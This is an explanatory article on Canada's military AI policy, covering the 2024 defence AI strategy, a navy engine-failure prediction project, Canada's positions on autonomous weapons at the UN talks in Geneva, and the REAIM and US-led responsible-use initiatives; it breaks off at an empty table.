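# Canadian defence and military AI policy

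## What the 2024 defence AI strategy commits Canada to

Canada's commitments on how its armed forces acquire and use artificial intelligence (AI) are spread across a 2024 strategy for the defence organisation, Canada's statements on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, two non-binding international initiatives on responsible use, and arrangements with the United States and NATO. No single law contains them all. The strategy belongs jointly to the Department of National Defence (DND), a civilian ministry, and the Canadian Armed Forces (CAF), the military, abbreviated together as DND/CAF in official documents. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, handles the diplomacy.

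International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to the military use of AI. It requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, and commanders to take precautions before and during an attack. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. States and people bear these duties whatever software they use.

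Much of the debate is about whether a person or a machine acts on a computer's output. A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends, and a person decides. Software that scans drone video and marks vehicles resembling rocket launchers is a decision-support system if an officer then decides whether to fire. A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any launcher it recognises would fit most definitions, and it could use the same recognition software as the decision-support system.

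### An "AI-enabled" force by 2030

The Department of National Defence (2024) published the DND/CAF Artificial Intelligence Strategy in March 2024, with a foreword by the deputy minister and the Chief of the Defence Staff. It defines AI as a computer's capability to do things "normally associated with human cognition, such as reasoning, learning, and self-improvement", which is broad enough to cover both chatbots and missile seekers. The strategy treats all existing AI as narrow, meaning built for particular tasks, and excludes general AI, which could match a person at any cognitive task. This division has quickly become dated, because general-purpose language models now do useful work across many fields and the department plans to give them to its own staff.

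The strategy's goal is for DND/CAF to be "AI-enabled" by 2030, in combat operations and in administration. According to the foreword, DND/CAF must move quickly because allies are adopting AI fast and adversaries can get it ever more cheaply, so a force that lags will lose its standing with its allies and its edge over its opponents. The strategy doesn't define what would count as meeting the goal, such as a share of systems or a list of functions that must use AI by 2030. DND/CAF promised instead to assess their current AI maturity and develop indicators from that baseline. Without a published baseline, it is hard to show that they have missed the goal.

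Most of the six guiding principles are managerial. DND/CAF are to build the data and secure computing that AI needs, overcome institutional scepticism, speed up procurement and testing, and invest where Canada already has strengths. They are to treat AI as a means to an end and choose it only where they can reasonably expect it to outperform existing methods. The principle most relevant to weapons is that AI should augment human decisions, not replace them, with more human involvement as the risk rises.

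The department acknowledged that its AI efforts were fragmented, with each command going its own way, skill concentrated in pockets, and no roadmap for coordinating investment. *When the Teeth Eat the Tail* (Engen, 2023), a review of Canadian defence AI written from a draft of the strategy, traces the fragmentation to the "balkanized" structure of DND/CAF. They consist of dozens of large units called "Level 1s" (L1s), whose heads report only to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the deputy minister or both. Each L1 has its own data requirements, IT systems and procurement processes.

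### The five lines of effort

The strategy's main promise for fielding and employing AI was a DND/CAF AI Centre, modelled on those the United States, Australia and Britain had already set up. The centre would hold expertise, test tools, help other units scale them up, and write the standards and checklists for buying and using AI. The commitments on fielding and employing AI also include the maturity assessment, the performance indicators and options for governance.

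The strategy treats change management as a matter of culture. The Department of National Defence conceded that its leadership had tended to reward conformity, that its spending favoured hardware, and that data owners were unwilling to share their data. It proposed to delegate AI decisions to the lowest appropriate level, encourage experimentation through promotion and recognition, and take a no-blame approach to early failure. Every new program would have to consider whether AI could help, and to budget for the data and staff from the start.

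Under ethics, safety and trust, the AI Centre was to write ethics principles, a risk framework and operating practices covering a system from design to retirement. Project teams must justify and document any decision to let software assist a human judgement, and must keep the result traceable. The department said that most of the many organisations with AI ethics principles have failed to explain how to apply them, so it can fairly be judged on whether it explains how to apply its own.

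According to the strategy's section on talent and training, military members with AI skills told the department that the specialty limited their careers, and some left or moved to the reserves because of it. DND/CAF promised to review workforce needs, list priority training, and create new ways to bring in skilled people, such as exchanges with industry, technical reserves and entry above the lowest rank.

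Under Partnerships, the strategy covers work with NATO, the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), universities, companies and other federal departments. The concrete actions are simpler procurement, common datasets with allies, staff exchanges with academia, and attention to supply-chain security and export controls.

None of these actions carries a date. The department left the timelines to a later implementation plan.

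### Predicting failures on navy ships

The strategy's most detailed example is typical of most military AI. In 2018 the Royal Canadian Navy asked an operational research centre within Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the department's science agency, whether sensor data could predict breakdowns at sea. The ships already had a monitoring system that recorded the state of their machinery every half second, producing trillions of data points.

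The researchers took three years of data from four systems on selected ships: the propulsion diesel engine, the diesel generator, the shaft line with its propellers, and the gearbox. They averaged the readings into five-minute blocks and classified each block as either normal running or the run-up to a failure. They used maintenance logs and deficiency reports to confirm which failures had happened.

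They then trained autoencoders on the data. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. For fault detection, the network usually learns from healthy machinery, so it rebuilds healthy readings well and unusual ones badly. The squared error between a set of readings *x* and its reconstruction *x̂*, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², serves as an alarm score, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

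In the first results, the algorithms predicted the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 per cent of the time. They also produced false positives, but the department did not say how often, and the tool's usefulness depends on that rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 ship-weeks precede a failure and that the software raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 980. It would catch 15 failures and raise 49 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in four would be real. That would be unacceptable to a targeting officer, but a maintenance crew could probably live with it, since a wasted inspection takes a few hours.

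As described, the software is a decision-support tool. It only raises a warning and does not stop engines or order parts, so the people who run and repair the ship still make the decisions. It was still an experiment, and the department judged the results good enough for further testing. The strategy's other detailed example, a chatbot that answers questions about military dress rules, had run only in test environments, where its developers put its accuracy at over 90 per cent.

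"AI-enabled" covers much more than engines and uniforms. The department listed capabilities including wargaming, facial recognition, route planning for bomb-disposal robots, prediction of troop and fleet movements, and analytics that recommend a course of action. It expects AI to help people "monitor, predict, target". The 2030 goal does not distinguish between maintenance and office software and software that proposes targets, so an organisation could become AI-enabled through either alone.

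### Weapons and the rules inside Canada

The strategy's central commitment on weapons is a single clause: "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop". It has no section on autonomous weapons and does not explain "in the loop", so it is unclear whether the human must choose each target or may approve a list, how much time that person needs, or what they must be able to see. Canada's diplomats use a different phrase, "appropriate human involvement", at the United Nations. The strategy also refers to an Annex A with a fuller list of areas for fielding AI, but the published table of contents has no annex.

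Canada has no statute written for military AI, so general rules apply. International humanitarian law binds the Canadian Armed Forces directly. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which Canada is a party, requires a legal review of new weapons. Nishtha Gupta, a public policy student writing in Policy Options in September 2025, notes that the Canadian military already conducts such reviews. The Department of National Defence also committed to fitting AI into the existing rules of engagement and targeting process, and to responding to guidance from outside review bodies: the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, a committee of parliamentarians, and the Privacy Commissioner.

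The federal government's main AI rule applies to only part of defence. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the public service, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The Department of National Defence (DND) lists the directive among the policies its strategy aligns with. The directive concerns administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, so it could plausibly cover a DND tool that screens job applicants. It was never meant for choosing targets, and the 2019 text excluded national security systems. In the strategy, DND acknowledges that some defence uses may fall outside Treasury Board policy and predicts that the gap between AI and the rules will widen.

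The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, but because of this exemption, little changed for the military's own systems.

The strategy instructs the L1s to work out guidance together for cases that no law or policy covers. This is an odd choice, because the strategy was supposed to fix fragmentation between the L1s, and the rules for the hardest cases now depend on their cooperation. Gupta instead proposes a public directive on military AI, with testing requirements, controls on engagement and accountability mechanisms. After a failure, a supplier would have to give event logs and model versions to independent reviewers, and the military would not deploy a system whose supplier refused.

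### What DND/CAF have done since 2024

The AI Centre opened on 29 July 2024, according to *Militarizing AI*, a commentary by Simpson, Paquette and colleagues for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The Department of National Defence (DND)'s *Overview of Level 1 Organizational Mandates and Priorities* places the centre in the new Digital Services Group, which also took over the Digital Transformation Office. The strategy had assigned that office to write the implementation plan, with milestones and performance indicators. DND's June 2026 progress note, *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future*, lists playbooks, governance frameworks, an inventory of AI projects and an annual conference. It mentions no dated plan and gives no measure of how far DND and the Canadian Armed Forces have progressed.

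The Department of National Defence's *The future is now at DRDC* (2026) names few tools, most of them modest and none of them weapons. It presents Shadow Maker, which helps staff black out sensitive passages in documents before release under access-to-information law. It also mentions research on tracking vessels, on trauma care in the field, and on telling post-traumatic stress disorder from concussion. Shadow Maker is the closest of these to a finished product, but the department does not say how many people use it.

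In its Departmental Plan for 2026-27, the Department of National Defence (2026) promised secure platforms for building AI, large language models for office work, and a method called "fight from prototype", which puts early-stage prototypes straight into operational settings. That method may well produce useful tools sooner, but it is in tension with the strategy's commitment to test and certify AI before use, and the plan does not explain how the two fit together. The plan promises evaluation and "red-teaming" to validate ethical performance, but it defines red-teaming as simulated cyberattack. Simulated attacks test whether an intruder could break into a system, so they would not reveal other failures, such as a target-recognition model mistaking ambulances for trucks.

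It is hard to establish how much of this Canada pays for. The plan puts total defence spending for 2026-27 at $51.7 billion (all sums are in Canadian dollars), but its AI section gives no figure for AI. The only sum there is $1 billion over 20 years for Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS), a program that funds outside inventors in many fields. Simpson and colleagues estimate that 65 to 70 per cent of the proposals that win its annual grants have an AI component. Defence funding in general is no longer scarce. The Department of National Defence's *2025-26 Departmental Results Report* (2026) records that Canada reached NATO's benchmark of 2 per cent of GDP in that fiscal year.

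Vanguard, a defence trade outlet, reported that Calian, a defence contractor, and Cohere, a Toronto AI company, had agreed to assess Cohere's North platform for defence use. North runs AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The agreement is between two firms and covers evaluation, so it is not evidence that the CAF use the product.

The Defence Industrial Strategy, which Prime Minister Mark Carney announced on 17 February 2026, concerns who will build such systems. The Government of Canada's *Canada's New Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026) lists ten "sovereign capabilities" that Canada wants to be able to produce and maintain at home, and cites an initial $6.6 billion from the 2025 budget. The law firm BLG's summary (2026) places AI under digital systems, with secure cloud and quantum computing. Uncrewed and autonomous systems, on land, in the air and on or under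 water, are a separate category. According to Mondaq's *Hard power homegrown*, the government will build at home where it can, form long-term partnerships where it cannot, and buy directly only as a last resort. The target, according to Mondaq's *2026 defence outlook*, is for Canadian firms to win 70 per cent of defence acquisitions within a decade.

These are goals for industry. Meeting them would not by itself put any AI system into service, but the goals could still affect weapons policy. The Government of Canada's *Canada advances Defence Industrial Strategy to strengthen security, sovereignty and prosperity* (2026) sets a goal of raising defence exports by half, with help from Global Affairs Canada. Global Affairs Canada, which negotiates limits on autonomous weapons, will therefore also promote sales of Canadian defence products, and autonomous systems are now a national priority in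 that field.

The national AI strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, adds little for defence. *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026) describes it as a ten-year strategy centred on technological sovereignty and public trust. In *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, another CIGI commentary, Marijan objects that the government treats AI largely as a domestic economic matter and mostly overlooks its security side. Marijan wants an AI foreign policy that covers export controls, alliances and the risks of military AI, and that explains what "Canadian values" means when financial interests or allies conflict with those values.

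### Too slow, or too loosely governed

The critics pull in two directions. Some think DND/CAF are adopting AI too slowly, and others that they are adopting it without enough rules.

Engen made the strongest case that adoption would be slow, but did so a year before the strategy appeared, so the argument reflects the situation at that time. Engen argued that the barriers were structural and cultural, not technical. In the 1990s the government cut the regular forces from 89,000 to 60,000 and cut headquarters and support staff by 45 per cent. Clerks and archivists were among the first to go, just as records were turning digital. By preserving fighting units at the expense of support staff, the military lost the people who managed the information that machine learning now needs. A promotion system that moves officers every two or three years and penalises specialists added to the problem. Engen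 concluded that large-scale defence AI was "extremely unlikely" this decade without major structural and cultural change.

The government has responded to some of Engen's points. The strategy acknowledges the fragmentation and the career problem in terms close to Engen's, and the AI Centre is an attempt at coordination. For procurement, Ottawa created the Defence Investment Agency in 2025. CFJC Today reports a claim that the agency brought forward the purchase of new army rifles by about two years, but also describes an internal DND review that still found disconnected databases, heavy oversight and excessive paperwork. The 2026-27 plan lists fragmented governance and low data maturity among the department's main risks, two years after the strategy identified the same problems. Defence budgets have grown far beyond what Engen had in view, but Engen did not describe money as the obstacle.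 The forecast still looks sound for large-scale use in operations, but weaker for office software, which the department can buy ready-made.

*Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence* (Salt, 2025) is more hopeful. It draws on an Ottawa conference for officials, researchers and industry, held by the Canadian Global Affairs Institute's Triple Helix initiative, so some attendees had products to sell. Salt calls the AI Centre an excellent first step and warns that debate must lead to tangible outputs. New destroyers and F-35 fighters will produce large amounts of data for the CAF, while classification rules keep sensitive material out of commercial tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. The department is responding with classified and Canadian-controlled cloud services, which it promises in its 2026-27 plan to adopt faster. Salt also asks for clear guidelines so that commanders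 do not have to decide alone, during an operation, whether a use of AI is acceptable. The response to this is less developed, since the June 2026 progress note mentions frameworks and guidance in development but nothing written specifically for commanders.

Simpson and colleagues, who work at DND but wrote in their own names, call the Canadian effort "embryonic" beside China's and want Canada to catch up by building with NATO allies. Gupta fears that the military will buy fast systems before anyone has defined how much human control they need. Both complaints can be true, since DND/CAF have fielded little that the public can see, and the rules for what they might field next are still mostly promises. Slow fielding has so far kept Gupta's problem small. If "fight from prototype" works as intended, DND/CAF will need those rules sooner than the strategy's undated list of actions suggests.

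## Human involvement and Canada's position on autonomous weapons

Canada's diplomats argue for "appropriate human involvement" in the use of force mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva. In 2023 they gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be a treaty (United Nations, 2025). From 2024 the group worked on a draft known as the rolling text, which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

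### What "appropriate human involvement" means

Canada set out its position most fully in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In the submission, human involvement covers both human judgement and human control. Roughly, judgement is a person's assessment of whether an attack would be lawful, and control is the means of making the weapon conform to that assessment. Commanders are accountable for all force used under their command, whether a subordinate or a machine applies it.

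Canada does not say in its submission how much human involvement is appropriate. It asks states to agree on this as a next step, and then to use what they agree to distinguish "fully autonomous weapons systems" from acceptable ones. It describes a fully autonomous system as one without appropriate human involvement. Canada's opposition to fully autonomous weapons is therefore narrower than it sounds, because it applies only to systems that lack such involvement. A weapon that finds and attacks targets unaided can be a LAWS without being fully autonomous in Canada's sense, provided people were sufficiently involved beforehand.

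The submission is also somewhat imprecise. Canada ties its phrase to one of the GGE's 11 guiding principles, under which people and machines can interact in various ways at various stages of a weapon's life. Yet Canada objects that fully autonomous weapons remove people from "part of the life cycle". Taken literally, that objection would apply to any missile that steers itself for the last few seconds, which Canada surely doesn't intend.

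Campaigners and many states prefer "meaningful human control", usually as a requirement in its own right. Canada used that phrase in a working paper filed in November 2025, but asked for such control only "where it is required to uphold" distinction, proportionality and precaution (Government of Canada, 2025). That qualifier makes control a means of obeying the law, so Canada isn't asking for it where an attacker can obey the law without it. Few people probably noticed the change in wording, because Canada had meant to deliver the paper as a speech, but the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks.

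The rolling text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Al-Monitor (2026) described as a measure to make systems that attack without human intervention comply with IHL. The phrase is close to Canada's standard, since both tie the human role to legal compliance and let it vary with the circumstances. But the rolling text also listed measures for exercising control, such as limits on the types of target and on where and for how long a weapon operates, while Canada's phrase comes with no such list.

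### What a weapons review can ensure

An Article 36 review must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Canada says its reviews ensure that every new weapon meets the country's legal obligations. It presents these reviews as its first means of keeping human involvement appropriate, followed by adherence to international humanitarian law throughout a weapon's life.

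A review examines a weapon and its expected uses, so it can't establish whether a particular future attack will be lawful. Software also changes after the review. At the GGE's final session, Britain proposed a new review whenever a change materially affects how a system selects and attacks targets, or the system's anticipated effects (United Nations transcript, 2 September 2026). The final report has no such provision, and Ireland and France both listed it among the omissions.

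Gupta argues in Policy Options that reviews should define and quantify the human control a weapon needs, and that people should have enough time and information to halt an operation. Reviewers would then have a standard that a weapon could fail. Canada has made the weaker suggestion that states voluntarily share good practice. The Department of National Defence has shown some interest in the purchasing stage, where it could impose requirements like Gupta's. It invited delegates to a 2026 briefing with SIPRI researchers who study how procurement can implement states' legal duties on military AI (SIPRI, 2026).

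### The ban that Canada promised

Canada's 2017 defence policy committed the armed forces to appropriate human involvement in the use of lethal capabilities. In December 2019 the government went further, instructing Foreign Minister François-Philippe Champagne in his mandate letter to "advance international efforts to ban the development and use of fully autonomous weapons systems". Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, welcomed this in *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2020). It hoped for a repeat of the Ottawa Process, the Canadian-led negotiations that produced the landmine treaty.

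Two years later, the group complained of silence on the issue. The Ploughshares Monitor's *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022) reports that the next foreign minister, Marc Garneau, inherited the instruction, that it seemed to have disappeared under Mélanie Joly, and that no one carried it out. In March 2022, Canada joined Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States in proposing "principles and good practices", which appeared to be voluntary. A group of 23 countries, including Austria and Ireland, wanted limits on certain weapons. Ploughshares attributed Canada's choice partly to American preferences, and suspected that the Department of National Defence was keener than Global Affairs Canada to keep its options open.

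In 2023 Canada and several allies, again including the United States, proposed draft articles to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with IHL and to regulate the others. The articles resembled law more than the 2022 principles did, but their prohibitions largely restated rules that already bound the sponsors.

Canada also supported General Assembly resolution 78/241 of December 2023, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on LAWS. By Canada's count, 163 other states did the same. Supporting a request for views committed Canada to little. Canada's main regret was that the resolution could have gone further on algorithmic bias.

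Canada has been most specific about bias. A recognition system trained on unrepresentative data may misidentify some groups of people more often than others, and Canada has contributed to working papers on the problem at the GGE. In its 2024 submission, Canada also reported that Indigenous and civil society partners had raised fears about harm to women and children. The GGE's final report calls for measures against bias, so Canada's work had some effect.

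### What Canada asked for in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the debates, more reliable for the substance of a speech than for its exact words. On the morning of 1 September, delegates discussed paragraph 25, which characterises lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and Canada took a position on three points of wording.

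Canada supported a British proposal to cover systems whose components "can" identify, select and engage a target. Israel preferred components that operate together "to" do these things, which ties the description more closely to the system's purpose. The British wording covers a weapon with an automatic mode even if its crew nearly always fires by hand, while under Israel's wording the owner could argue that the automatic mode is incidental. The British and Canadian approach prevailed. On 4 September the chair stated for the record that the test is a system's capability, regardless of its purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript.

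Canada also wanted "force" instead of "lethal force", on the grounds that it was clearer about which systems the paragraph covers and closer to IHL. Belgium feared that "lethal" would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and Denmark noted that IHL's rules on weapons contain no test of lethality. Greece considered lethality essential. "Force" clearly covers a drone that hunts unmanned radars, for example, but whether "lethal force" does is debatable. Japan thought the choice mattered less because another subparagraph already covered systems whose use kills no one.

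The most difficult dispute was over an exemption from paragraph 25 that applies if the people behind the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway's examples were an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate and a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. Britain wanted to require that people also determine the "circumstances" of the engagement. Canada agreed, because this would deal with the question of time, and said it could also accept an American alternative, "timing of attack".

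Each added condition makes the exemption harder to claim, and so brings more weapons within the definition. Suppose an officer picks out one truck and launches a munition that follows it for an hour before striking. Israel held that the critical human judgement is complete once someone has chosen the target, so this weapon would be exempt. With "circumstances" added, it would be exempt only if the officer had also settled the conditions of the strike, such as the truck being on open road. Singapore objected that people can only anticipate circumstances, not determine them. China objected to an earlier version, "moment of engagement", because operators of weapons set off by their victims, which have existed since the First World War, never know that moment in advance.

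That afternoon the discussion moved to what people must do when they use such weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Canada described judgement as the human role in deciding which actions will keep an attack's anticipated effects lawful. Those actions can be direct or indirect control, before or during the attack. Canada preferred to keep "human judgement and control" but would accept "control and human judgement" if the text still left people to decide how much control was necessary. The order matters because "human" describes only the judgement in the second version. Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest continuous human supervision. The final report uses the new order.

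Canada also said that the listed measures of control should depend on context, that they were not existing obligations, and that they did not all have to be applied together. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes international humanitarian law, disagreed. It regards every measure as a required minimum, though the details may vary from case to case.

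Canada wanted a wide definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and flexible duties for those who use them. The two positions are consistent, because classifying a weapon as LAWS restricts its owner little if the duties are flexible. Together, they also make it hard to say which weapons Canada would refuse to use.

### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

Canada's frigates carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that in automatic mode can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Under the chair's reading of paragraph 25, it would count as a LAWS when used, even though its purpose is defensive, because the crew determines a class of targets (fast objects approaching the ship) and the gun chooses among them.

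Canada's standard ordinarily allows the gun's automatic mode. The crew decides when to switch it on, knows what traffic is nearby and can turn the gun off, so it has indirect control, exercised mostly before the attack. Singapore argued in Geneva, using air defence as its example, that no human can usefully intervene during an engagement when a threat arrives within seconds. The 2024 strategy's rule that lethal applications must keep a human "in the loop" is harder to reconcile with automatic mode, and forbids it if the rule means that a person must approve each shot.

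If the ship moves to a strait under a busy air route and the crew leaves the gun on automatic for two days, the context has changed, and Canada's wording implies that the crew must do more. The wording does not specify whether they must narrow the firing sector, have a person approve each engagement, or stop using automatic mode altogether.

The loitering munition is a harder case. Suppose an operator sends one to search an area for two hours and strike any vehicle it recognises as a mobile rocket launcher. This too is a LAWS on the chair's reading, since the operator has named a class of targets and left the machine to choose among them. Whether the human involvement was appropriate is less clear. The operator chose the area, the duration and the type of vehicle, which might suffice as indirect control. But the operator doesn't know who will be beside the launcher when the munition finds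 it, and proportionality depends on that.

The risk of a false match depends on the area as much as on the weapon. Suppose the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a launcher with probability *q*, independently each time. If it examines *n* civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at one in a thousand, that is about 2 per cent for 20 vehicles in a desert and about 86 per cent for 2,000 in a town. A legal review that recorded only the error rate would not show this difference.

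Canada asks for effects that people can reasonably anticipate and for unpredictability that is "sufficiently low". A short search of empty desert by an autonomous weapon would probably meet these criteria and a long search of a town would not, but Canada gives no threshold for cases in between.

The ICRC wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A rocket launcher qualifies, but a pickup truck becomes a military target only through its use, so the ICRC's rule would bar a munition that searches for pickups. Canada's standard would let the commander decide whether to use one.

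### Whether a treaty would add anything

In 2024, Canada argued against rushing into a treaty on autonomous weapons. It reasoned that international humanitarian law (IHL) requires accountable humans, so a weapon that operates without human control and accountability cannot comply with IHL and is already unlawful. Canada therefore considered it "unclear at this stage" what gaps a new treaty would fill, though it did not rule one out.

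Few states dispute that people must stay accountable for the use of autonomous weapons, but whether they can is a harder question. Ploughshares asked whether the programmer, the commander, or the developer of the recognition software would answer for a wrongful killing. Canada's answer is the commander. That works for a careless commander, but much less well for one who used an approved weapon as instructed and could not have foreseen its mistake. The state would still be responsible for a violation, but a criminal court would struggle to convict anyone.

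Canada's claim that a weapon without human involvement cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) depends on what counts as involvement. If launching the weapon is enough, the claim is true but excludes almost no weapons, since somebody launches every weapon. If involvement means supervising the weapon as it attacks, the claim excludes many weapons, but IHL does not clearly require such supervision. In the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross, IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This is a better version of Canada's premise because it specifies what human involvement is supposed to achieve.

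The claim that the gap is unclear is the weakest step, because Canada asks states to agree on where acceptable autonomy ends, and the lack of an agreed line is a gap. In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (July 2026), the legal scholar Craig Martin accuses Canada of "studied ambiguity" for supporting a ban on fully autonomous weapons while avoiding concrete support for negotiating binding rules. He argues that the rolling text closely matched what Canada says it wants. He also thinks delay has become harmful, since armed forces have arguably already used weapons or AI targeting with very little human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran.

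Canada's best reply is that the states with the most capable systems might not join a treaty. Singapore told the CCW parties in September that a premature treaty would hardly be effective without them. Such a treaty might even weaken existing law if non-members claimed that only members faced limits. States can also take useful steps short of a treaty. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that "ban or bust" talk can hide points on which states already agree. On this view, Canada does more good by helping to clarify the law in a forum that includes the United States, Russia and China.

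This is a good argument for staying in the CCW and drafting carefully, but it doesn't justify vagueness about what the draft should contain. In 2024 Canada wanted autonomous weapons to be highly trustworthy, with low unpredictability. The GGE's final report dropped the requirements for predictability and reliability. Canada could now use its own submission to name at least one gap.

### The Review Conference

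The GGE adopted its report on 5 September, but the agreed elements are not binding. Brazil, with Ireland and Norway, had spoken that week for 47 states that wanted to use them as the basis for negotiations. Brazil had led a similar statement by 42 states in September 2025, and by March 2026 more than 70 supported that position. Martin's brief came out after the September 2025 and March 2026 counts and still urged Canada to support negotiations on the rolling text, which suggests that Canada had not joined those states.

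The parties met again the following week to prepare for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Canada did not speak in the general debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), or in the session on future work on LAWS. There, Austria, Mexico, New Zealand and others called for a mandate to negotiate. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and said that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. Canada's standard is more demanding because Canada seeks a common understanding, but the practical difference is small until states reach one.

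At the conference in November, the parties gave experts two years to develop an instrument and left its legal form undecided. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The compromise fits Canada's practice of keeping both options open. But the experts now have to specify what users of these weapons must do, and Canada will have to say which control measures it would accept as obligations.

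## Responsible use: the REAIM summits and the US-led Political Declaration

The Geneva talks cover only weapons that choose their own targets. Canada's main international commitments on other military uses of AI come from two voluntary initiatives on responsible use. The Netherlands and South Korea lead a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023.

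In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) write that the Declaration covers many uses of AI, including payroll, recruitment, promotion, intelligence, decision support and weapons. Steene helped to develop the Declaration at the Pentagon. On this reading, it covers both the navy's software for predicting engine failures and loitering munitions.

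A voluntary commitment differs from a treaty mainly in the consequences of breaking it. Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaches an international obligation must stop and make reparation. A political declaration creates no legal obligation, so other states can complain about a breach but have no legal claim, and a new government can ignore what the last one signed. Because declarations aren't binding, governments can agree on them quickly, cover systems they would never open to inspection, and revise the text as the technology changes. A state can also write the commitments into its own orders and contracts, which makes them binding on its soldiers and suppliers.

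### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The first REAIM summit met in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Shortly beforehand, Project Ploughshares' *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?* criticized Canada for contributing little to most international discussions of the subject. Around 60 states, including Canada, endorsed the summit's Call to Action. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, the signatories committed themselves to using military AI in accordance with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security. This commitment required little change from them because the law already bound them.

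In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a Blueprint for Action. Global News' *Canada plans to use AI in military* (2024) reported that Canada, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were among them, and that China, Russia and Israel were not. Under the Blueprint, people should be able to understand and explain what AI systems produce, and responsibility can never pass to machines.

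Defence Minister Bill Blair promised the summit that "humans will always remain at the forefront of significant decisions" and that AI would improve the work of military personnel without replacing them (Department of National Defence, *Minister of National Defence Remarks*, 2024). This promise is looser than the 2024 strategy's rule that lethal applications must keep a human in the loop, because Blair did not say which decisions are significant. He also said Canada remained committed to developing a framework for responsible military use of AI, including measures against gender and racial bias.

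Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026, five months later than planned. Its outcome document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, is much more practical. It recommends legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, testing tied to defined uses, audit trails, incident reporting, and a responsible official in each government, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer. Under the document, decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it, and the appropriate degree of human involvement depends on the context, the system's function, and human factors such as training and fatigue. This is close to the standard Canada defends in Geneva, but applied to software that only gives advice. Several recommendations begin with "consider" or "encourage", so a state could endorse the document and do little.

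Even so, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed at the summit, and the United States and China opted out, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Canada signed. Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, still not including the United States or China. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, as ThePrint reported. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) adds that some governments held back because they were unsure of their future relations with Washington or Beijing and did not want to endorse principles that might later prove awkward. Both explanations are plausible, and neither gives much reason to hope that voluntary texts will gradually become firmer commitments.

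### The Declaration and its working groups

The United States unveiled the Political Declaration at the Hague summit. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed it, and the South China Morning Post named Canada among the endorsers later that month. The total had reached 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

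The Declaration contains ten measures. The first is for states to make their armed forces adopt the principles. At a meeting outside Washington in March 2024, delegates divided the other nine among three working groups (Breaking Defense, *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 2024).

| Working group | Leads | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
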